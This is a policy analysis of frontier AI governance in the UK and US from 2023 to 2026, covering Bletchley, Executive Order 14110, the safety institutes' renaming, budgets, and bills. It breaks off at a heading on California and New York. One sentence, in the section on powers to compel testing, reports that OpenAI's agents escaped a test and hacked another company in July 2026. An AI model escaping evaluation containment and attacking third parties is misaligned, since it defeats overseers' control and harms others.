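Representatives of 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. China and the United States both signed. The declaration sets no deadlines or duties and lets each country classify risks according to its own circumstances.

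On the second day a smaller group, which included ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies but not China, discussed testing. Ministers later told Parliament that the summit had produced a "joint agreement" to test frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is much weaker. It records that participants recognised the importance of working together on testing, and that governments planned to invest in it "depending on their circumstances". The summit's most concrete product was a scientific report on AI risks, which Sunak compared to the work of the UN's climate panel. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead it, and the new institute provided its secretariat.

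The summit also served as a deadline for other governments. On 30 October the G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers, and Biden signed his executive order the same day. In London on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute, and the British institute opened the next day. ChatGPT had prompted this activity almost a year earlier, but much of it produced results within these four days because ministers needed something to announce.

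### The United States: promises, an order and an institute

The US Congress held many hearings on AI. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In September Senator Chuck Schumer began a series of nine closed forums on AI. None of this led to a law on frontier models, and the White House acted without one.

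The White House began by asking companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and no one had the power to enforce them.

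Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October, made part of this a legal duty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found.

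Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the data came mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was lower because officials worried about engineered pathogens and because biological models are much smaller than chatbots. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. No publicly known model had reached the general threshold when Biden signed the order, so it would apply only to future models. Five weeks later, the EU agreed on a general threshold ten times lower.

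The order didn't require any model to pass a test or give any agency the power to block a release. Most of its other instructions were to federal agencies such as NIST, which had to write guidelines on testing models by attacking them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The US AI Safety Institute came from the same push, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo placed it inside NIST. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* covered it together with the British institute, and the two agreed from the start to cooperate. In March 2024 Congress cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth but provided up to $10 million for the American institute. The British taskforce had started with about twelve times that amount, though over a longer period and for a wider purpose.

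### Did the companies gain most?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that ChatGPT was a focusing event that concentrated more power in the largest technology companies. They add a technology stream to Kingdon's three streams and say that these companies dominate it because they own the models and the infrastructure. The companies use this position, mostly in their own interest, to influence which problems governments notice, which solutions look feasible and what politicians want. The researchers cite lobbying expenditure and the companies' growing role in research among the sources of this influence.

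Events in London and Washington fit this account well. Sunak justified his policy partly by citing the developers' own warnings, and his institute could test only what they let it see. The White House's first safety measure was a set of promises by the companies. In a follow-up on the largest firms as "super policy entrepreneurs", the same researchers found fewer clashes between governments and big technology companies than they had expected, according to the National University of Singapore's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*.

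The EU fits this argument less well. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days, and the final law still bound his company. In the last weeks of negotiations, the hardest lobbying against the rules came from governments protecting smaller European firms, so "Big Tech" does not describe everyone who tried to weaken them. Spending on lobbying also measures effort rather than success. A fair test would compare what companies asked for with what they got, and in 2023 OpenAI asked for a licensing system that no Western government created. The argument is strongest on access and expertise, where governments depended on the companies they wanted to check.

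### Was the window too small?

In December 2024 Anton Leicht, then a researcher at the German think tank KIRA, judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht 2024) that the opportunity had been too small for what safety advocates wanted from it. In his view, California's main safety bill had failed, Biden's order was in danger, the EU's rules were unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI, and only Britain seemed secure.

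He blamed the timing. Advocates were asking for rules on abilities that models did not yet have, so the drawbacks were immediate while any benefits would come later. They also had to describe the dangers vividly to get attention, and those who had stressed biological weapons lost credibility when early studies found that chatbots gave little help with them. Campaigning for binding rules also brought allies whom the right disliked, and gave opponents a reason to organise. In his view, advocates should have worked to found, fund and legally protect the safety institutes, which had met far less resistance, and left the fight over regulation until the risks were easier to see.

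Two years on, it is possible to check much of this.

| Commitment of 2023 | Form | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Statute, agreed in December 2023 and adopted in 2024 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Unit of NIST | Continues as CAISI |
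| UK AI Safety Institute | Unit of a ministry | Continues as the AI Security Institute |
| Interim Measures in China | Rules issued by agencies | In force |
| Bletchley Declaration | Political statement | Still binds nobody |

Leicht was right about the order and about the institutes, which were more durable than the fight around them suggested. The American institute came out of the same White House programme as the order but survived the order's repeal.

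He was too pessimistic about Europe. EU legislators have since delayed other parts of the AI Act, but the rules for general-purpose models took effect on time. These rules are also the clearest case of what he advised against, a binding law on risks that were still mostly in the future. They were easier to pass because the AI Act was already moving through the legislature and supporters only had to win an amendment. If supporters had waited for clearer evidence, they would have had to persuade the Commission to propose a new law.

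The warnings about biology also seem better founded now. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. But the advocates were early, and a minister who heard the warning in 2023 and saw nothing happen may still find them less credible.

Leicht assumes that AI becomes more dangerous gradually, so that smaller accidents give politicians another chance to act. He acknowledges that his argument is less persuasive if progress comes in jumps. His preferred course is also hard to judge because nobody followed it fully. When he wrote, neither Parliament nor Congress had passed a law giving its institute a permanent legal basis.

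## Changes of government in the United Kingdom, 2024 and 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute was eight months old and had no basis in law when the Conservatives, who had founded it, lost the general election of 4 July 2024. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats, enough to pass almost any law it wanted. Labour later changed its leader, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The institute grew after the election and moved to another ministry after Burnham took office. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers never introduced the bill.

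### Computing money, cancelled and restored

In August 2024 the new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced less than a year before. £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of national computing clusters for researchers. Ministers said the Conservatives had promised the money without putting it in any budget, which the Conservatives disputed. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

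The government restored most of the money within a year. In the Spending Review of June 2025, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that housed the institute, also committed £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, according to its annual accounts (DSIT, 2026). Together these sums exceed the amount cancelled, although the Edinburgh figure is a maximum.

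The £1 billion is part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy from January 2025, so safety was not the main reason for the reversal. But the cancellation affected the institute, because the £1.5 billion of computing equipment listed on its website includes the supercomputer programme. For ten months the institute had a claim to less computing power than ministers had promised it, though its own budget was unaffected.

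### Two years of promising a bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models but named no bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a law would follow in 2025, and that it would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers.

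The government then put the plan in writing. *Government responds on governance of AI*, by the lawyer Emma Radmore, summarises its reply to a Commons committee. Ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on rules for the small number of frontier developers. They also said they would put the institute on a statutory footing, which means that an Act of Parliament would establish it and define its job. A Treasury minister made the same promise about the institute in early 2025, in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*. On 31 March 2025 Feryal Clark, then the junior minister for AI, still called legislation a clear ambition in a written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

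By then ministers were already delaying the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration, as the Guardian had reported in February. According to *Fake bridge, real consequences*, a commentary by the consultancy SEC Newgate, they postponed it again later in 2025 in favour of a "comprehensive" bill that might not arrive until mid-2026 or later. The wider bill would also have had to settle a bitter copyright dispute between AI developers and the creative industries, which had little to do with frontier safety.

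Ministers' answers changed at about the same time. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark replied that existing regulators should control most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, for example, the medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices, but nobody licenses the underlying model. In October 2025 Clark's successor, Kanishka Narayan, was asked about compulsory testing and described the institute's tests as "voluntary collaboration", according to Parallel Parliament. There was still no bill in mid-2026.

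### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the closing declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The renaming came seven months after the election and less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, so the change of government cannot fully explain it.

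In the written statement that followed, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". The institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not cover freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias or discrimination, which he said other parts of his department dealt with. He also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

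Kyle wrote that the institute's staff had "always focussed on" these priorities. That is mostly true, but the 2023 founding document had also listed harm to society among the first subjects for testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope.

The institute kept its work on loss of control. Kyle cited the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio led after Bletchley, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. After it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it still listed research on whether models behave as their developers intend, how to oversee a model that doesn't, and whether models can copy themselves or evade control. Two other research areas, on AI's influence over people and on the resilience of society, cover some of what "harm to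 society" had meant. The list doesn't show how many people work on each subject, so staff could have moved towards crime and cyberattacks without the list changing.

The new name mattered politically because it gave ministers a reason to keep the institute even if they did not want to regulate AI. DSIT's *Performance report* for 2024–25 linked the change to AI's risks to national security.

### The institute's money and staff

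The most useful official figures are in budget plans that the technology department published in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). They confirm the widely reported £66 million, but only for one year.

| Financial year | Money for the institute | Kind of figure | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | Initial £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it, announced as one sum | Announcement | 14 researchers in 2023 |
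| 2025–26 | £66 million | Departmental budget | More than 100 technical staff |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | Plan | |
| 2027–28 | £60 million | Plan | |
| 2028–29 | £60 million | Plan | |
| 2029–30 | £60 million | Plan | |

The £100 million was partly for other purposes, so it cannot be compared with the later figures. The last four rows add up to the £240 million that Reeves pledged in the Spending Review. Ministers presented this as new backing for the institute, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* counted it within £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but it gives the institute £6 million a year less than it had in 2025–26. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about a sixth less than £66 million did four years earlier.

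The institute's share of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for the four years is about 0.4 percent. Officials wrote in a footnote that the money was meant to "maintain current operations". Labour's plan runs to 2030, like the Conservatives' conditional pledge of 2023. Other science bodies did better, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky research projects and was due to grow from £184 million to £400 million a year.

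DSIT warned that its spending might not match these plans, and it reserved the right to move money between years and away from programmes that underperformed. The plans predate the £120 million that ministers announced in October 2026.

The staff figures show fast growth, though they cover different groups. In 2023 the taskforce had 14 researchers, according to an undated answer on Parallel Parliament. By the time of the July 2026 accounts, the institute had more than 100 technical staff, who may include engineers who do no research. Neither figure includes policy or operations staff.

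The number of models tested, ministers' favourite measure of the institute's output, is less informative. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models. He gave the same number in April 2026, and DSIT repeated it in July. Officials were probably reusing an old count, since the institute is unlikely to have tested hardly any new models in nine months.

### The end of the technology department

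Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023 to give science and technology their own seat in the cabinet, and Burnham abolished it within days of taking office.

Frontier safety had not been prominent in the department's last months. On 8 July 2026 Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, told MPs she was proudest of the support for British AI companies, a ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in technology (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). None of the ten principal risks listed in DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 is about dangerous abilities in AI models, but this is limited evidence because the list covers threats to the department's own goals.

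Burnham's ministers justified the abolition in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* by arguing that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in every department. According to Koopman's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* (2026), the decision began in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government. A former DSIT adviser told Koopman that Cabinet Office civil servants had resented losing control of digital government in 2024. Neither account involves a judgement about AI safety.

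| Function | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, AI strategy, AI in the civil service | The prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure, semiconductors | Business department |
| Cyber security, online safety, digital government | Culture department |
| AI Economics Institute | The prime minister's office and the Treasury, jointly |

The AI minister's post was also split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, and its holder, Narayan, attended cabinet without being a full member. When he gave evidence in February 2026 for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he was Minister for AI Opportunities, a junior post in a single ministry. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham had said he needed persuading to have a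 cabinet minister dedicated to AI. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, was responsible for strategy.

The government's defence, reported by Computer Weekly, was that AI policy had gained prominence from the direct involvement of the prime minister's office and from Narayan's promotion. This is plausible for the institute, because the move brought it back to the centre of government, where its predecessor had begun. The institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI.

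The critics had the better argument on AI policy as a whole. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called DSIT's creation a rare reorganisation with a clear logic. Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that it was unclear how much of this work the AI minister would oversee day to day. The institute that Kyle had renamed to stress security was now in a different department from cyber security policy.

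The disruption lasted for months. In August MPs complained that nobody knew where DSIT's civil servants would go (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*). In September ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department and that some staff were waiting for a posting (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had not confirmed its July request for a meeting for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs are away.

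### Powers to compel testing

The Guardian reported in September 2026 that the government's work on compelling companies to submit their models for testing had lapsed. The public record before and after the handover is consistent with that report. In April and May, Narayan defended point-of-use regulation and the institute's voluntary arrangements with companies. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering "additional statutory requirements". Her letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

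The reorganisation is a plausible cause of the lapse, since the officials who would have drafted such powers had just lost their department. But the handover to Burnham probably ended a plan that had already lost its political support. Starmer's ministers had promised a bill and were defending the lack of one by the summer of 2025, and nothing suggests that a bill was close in July 2026.

### The case for waiting and the case against

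Ministers gave several reasons for not legislating. In April 2026, Narayan was asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities. He replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, so regulators should oversee the "vast majority" of systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In January, he had also pointed to existing laws that cover some of the dangers, including the Procurement Act 2023, which lets public bodies turn away risky suppliers, and the laws on chemical and biological incidents, according to Parallel Parliament.

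The remaining reason was that voluntary testing worked. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that developers gave the institute early access because they respected it, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes debates. Narayan added that the institute's findings led companies to change their models before release.

The argument about point-of-use regulation does not answer the case for the bill. Labour had never proposed to license every AI system. Its promise concerned the handful of companies at the frontier, and the words "most" and "vast majority" in the argument leave room for that exception. The second reason is also only a partial answer, because a procurement law controls what the state buys and does not affect what a developer builds or releases. The third reason is stronger. The institute did obtain access from the leading developers without any legal power, and a company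 that resents an inspector can obey the law while sharing less than it used to. But outsiders cannot check how often the tests changed a model, and the access lasts only as long as the companies agree to it.

Critics in Parliament focused on that dependence. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's tests had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The example is only partly fair, since the institute mainly tests for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

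More than 100 MPs and peers had called for binding rules on frontier AI by the time of SEC Newgate's commentary, but their proposals differed. Speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026 wanted licences for advanced AI, new safeguards in a pending cyber security bill and a statutory footing for the institute, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). In the same week the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent systems (UnHerd, 2026). In October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In December it still would not commit to a law.

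### Why the institute outlasted the bill

The institute would stay open unless the government decided to close it, but the bill could not pass without a consultation, a draft, agreement between departments and parliamentary time. Any change of minister could interrupt that work. In two years the technology brief went from Kyle to Kendall and then to several ministers at once, and at each change the institute was operating and the bill was still unwritten.

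The institute's low cost also protected it, because at £66 million a year it was too small for a new chancellor looking for savings to notice beside £1.3 billion of computing projects. No one powerful wanted it closed, either. AI companies got free expert testing from a body that could not punish them, whereas the bill would have bound them and risked a quarrel with Washington.

The institute was also useful to governments with different aims. Sunak's ministers wanted to lead the world on extreme risks. Kyle argued that Britain could not get the economic benefits of AI without controlling its dangers, and Burnham wanted AI policy near his own office. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, by March 2026 the institute coordinated an international network of testing bodies and had agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts. Closing it would therefore have hurt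 Britain diplomatically.

Labour was willing to legislate on some AI harms. Ministers took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to apply the rules on illegal content to chatbots, and promised to ban apps that generate fake nude images. These harms had identifiable victims and had already happened, which is the kind of event that Birkland found most likely to move policy. Until July 2026, the harms that the frontier bill addressed were mostly in the future. The bill reached the agenda in 2024, when Labour had the votes to pass it, but failed at what Signé calls the decision window.

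Neither handover tested the institute severely, because neither incoming prime minister had campaigned against it and both belonged to a party that had promised to strengthen it. The institute still has no basis in statute, and the department that planned the £60 million a year no longer exists.

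## The United States after the 2024 election

Donald Trump won the presidential election of 5 November 2024 on a Republican platform that promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Republicans also won narrow majorities in both chambers of Congress. They could pass budget measures alone, but most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so changing AI law would take Democratic support. Because Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, the American handover is a harder test than the British one of which commitments survive a change of government.

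### What a signature could undo

On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of other Biden actions. This ended the order's instructions, including the requirement that developers report on their most powerful models to the government, but did not automatically cancel what officials had already done under them. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review that earlier work and suspend, revise or withdraw whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

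The reporting requirement was the strongest safety measure in Biden's order and the easiest to end. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. A finished rule would have needed a separate repeal.

| Part of Executive Order 14110 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on training and safety tests | Ended, since Commerce never finished the permanent rule |
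| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | The White House budget office replaced them in April 2025, but kept testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses |
| NIST guidance on generative AI | Still available and still voluntary |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Trump ordered a new version in May 2025, and officials missed the 90-day deadline |
| National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power | Continues as a pilot |
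| Threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Gone from federal policy, but California uses it in its 2025 law |

Most of the parts that survived suited the new administration. Trump's officials wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and an agency that tests a system before relying on it is less likely to end up in a scandal. The research resource had support in Congress, which had asked a task force to plan it in 2021. Lawmakers gave the pilot $30 million for 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The duty on private companies had no comparable support inside the government.

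### The American institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute stayed open after the order was revoked because Biden's commerce secretary had set it up within NIST under the agency's existing powers. Its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to new models before and after release, did not depend on the order either. But no statute mentioned the institute, so the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have closed it with a memo. Its director left in February 2025, and the administration left the institute's staff out of the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris.

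On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would now be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate models for risks related to cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' models and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, two tasks that had little to do with safety as Biden's officials understood it.

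The testing work therefore continued, but it covered a narrower set of risks and served a more nationalist purpose. The UK had similarly narrowed its institute's scope four months earlier. Peters and Hogwood would probably classify the American change as maintenance under a new name, since the same unit in the same agency kept its main function.

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, the White House gave CAISI more than a dozen tasks. These included evaluating frontier models for national security risks with other agencies, assessing Chinese models, including how closely they followed Communist Party positions, and helping agencies write their own tests. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. CAISI's survival had been in doubt in February, but senior officials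 now had a use for it. However, the plan was a policy document and provided no money.

### Following the money from 2024 to 2027

The US fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. Biden asked for about $50 million for 2025, but Congress never passed a normal spending bill for that year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025), Congress instead extended most accounts at their 2024 levels without earmarks (sums that legislators set aside for named projects, usually in their own states or districts).

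Trump proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a Democratic summary. Congress rejected the cut in the final deal, which the House passed 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

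| Fiscal year | NIST total | NIST without earmarks | American institute / CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | About $1,460 million | About $1,157 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2025, enacted | $1,157 million | $1,157 million | No increase |
| 2026, enacted | $1,847 million | $1,184 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027, president's request | $854 million | $854 million | $27 million or $28 million |
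| 2027, House bill | $1,300 million | $1,025 million | |

NIST received $1.85 billion for 2026, 60 percent more than in 2025, but earmarks account for 96 percent of the increase. Congress protected the agency from the cut that Trump wanted. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), co-written by the director of NIST's budget office, shows that funding for building repairs rose by $40 million, while funding for NIST's own laboratories, whose work includes measuring AI systems, fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

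Within that total, Congress gave "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement work, with "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. Both figures are from the statement that accompanied the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI in 2026, and by its own count it has $56 million in AI funding for the year. The words "up to" set only a maximum for CAISI, so NIST would have obeyed the instruction by giving it $6 million. The other $45 million or more pays for NIST's AI research outside CAISI, much of which began years before the institute existed.

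CAISI's funding ceiling was $10 million, the same as in 2024 and worth less after inflation, but several reports attributed the full $55 million to it. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, for instance, describes the $55 million as the centre's largest allocation ever and its operating budget, then assigns $10 million to CAISI's operations a few lines later. The larger figure would mean that Trump's Congress had multiplied the institute's budget by more than five in two years.

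A smaller but also common mistake is to treat a funding ceiling as a fixed amount. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators to ask for more money (ARI, 2026). They correctly separated CAISI's $10 million from the rest, but they called it "allocated" and left out the words "up to".

The floor had some protection because, according to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had to follow the statement's directions and ask the appropriations committees before cutting a listed programme or moving its money elsewhere. This mattered in 2026 because the administration had frozen or redirected money at several science agencies the year before.

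Even at its maximum, CAISI's funding was less than 1 percent of NIST's budget excluding earmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million, roughly eight times CAISI's maximum.

### A smaller NIST with a larger CAISI

For 2027 the administration asked for less money for NIST and more for CAISI. It requested $854 million for NIST, 54 percent below the 2026 total. That percentage again exaggerates the cut, because only the 2026 total includes earmarks. Excluding them, the cut is about 28 percent, and more than half of it would come from ending a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers.

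AI was the main exception. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a staff briefing for a July hearing, reports that AI funding in NIST's programme for emerging technologies would rise from $56 million to $73 million and pay for 34 new posts. Most of the increase would go to CAISI, with $11 million to evaluate American and foreign systems for abilities, vulnerabilities and security threats, and $5 million for research and published tests of frontier models. Officials justified the $5 million partly as a way to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

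Committee staff say the increase would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million, while Gates and Szakal say it would grow from $11 million to $28 million. The difference probably comes from about $0.9 million in routine adjustments, which NIST's figure seems to include. By either estimate, CAISI's budget would more than double while NIST shrank. The same request would cut NIST's biotechnology funding by a third, from $57 million to $38 million, although officials also wanted CAISI to test models for biological threats. CAISI could hire its own specialists, but it relies on NIST's laboratories for expertise in measurement.

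Congress has again been more generous to NIST than the president. The House bill contains $1.3 billion, or $1.03 billion without earmarks, and keeps the manufacturing programme, but it would cut the laboratories to $725 million, slightly below Trump's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST, and the draft bill is dated 12 November 2026. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee named AI among the fields it wanted NIST and two other science agencies to support.

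These are all proposals. The government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under a stopgap, agencies normally continue at the previous year's rate and cannot start new programmes, so CAISI entered fiscal 2027 with about $11 million, compared with the $27 million requested.

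### Bills to put CAISI into law

A statute would fix the main weakness that the 2025 handover exposed, which is that a commerce secretary can close or repurpose CAISI alone. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI. The bill would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

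Congress must still appropriate the money it authorises, and $20 million a year is less than the administration had requested for 2027. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than Britain spends on its institute. He argued that CAISI would have too many duties for the smaller budget, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported an increase but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

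The committee did add work for CAISI, telling it to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves, according to the House Science Committee. It also added standards for AI agents and research into explaining how models reach their answers. The sponsor of a proposal for child safety tests withdrew it.

The 29–0 vote shows that CAISI had support in both parties, which Biden's order never had. It is weaker evidence that Congress would fund the centre, because members could agree that it should exist and postpone the argument about its size. The bill still had to pass both chambers.

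Obernolte was also working on a wider law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page draft on 4 June, days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The draft would give CAISI a legal basis, impose duties on large developers and temporarily ban state laws about AI development. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, it would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

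### Attempts to override the states

After Trump revoked Biden's order, states were the only American governments imposing safety duties on frontier developers, and his allies tried several ways to stop the states. A president cannot cancel a state law, and federal law overrides state law only where Congress has legislated or has given an agency the power to make rules.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern the budget, so Republican senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

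Republican leaders tried again that autumn, at Trump's urging, to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but gave up in December (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. The national law he wanted Congress to write would exempt child protection. A president can have the government sue under existing law, but a judge has to agree that the state law is invalid.

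The 2026 draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the largest developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The 2025 proposal in Congress would have barred state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal ones.

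According to CQ Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp, the plan had critics in Trahan's own party, and the ban on state rules had brought her significant criticism before the draft came out. A federal law with audits would give safety advocates more than most state laws do, but a state that suspended its own rules could not easily recover the three lost years if Congress or a future administration weakened the federal ones.

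### California and New York

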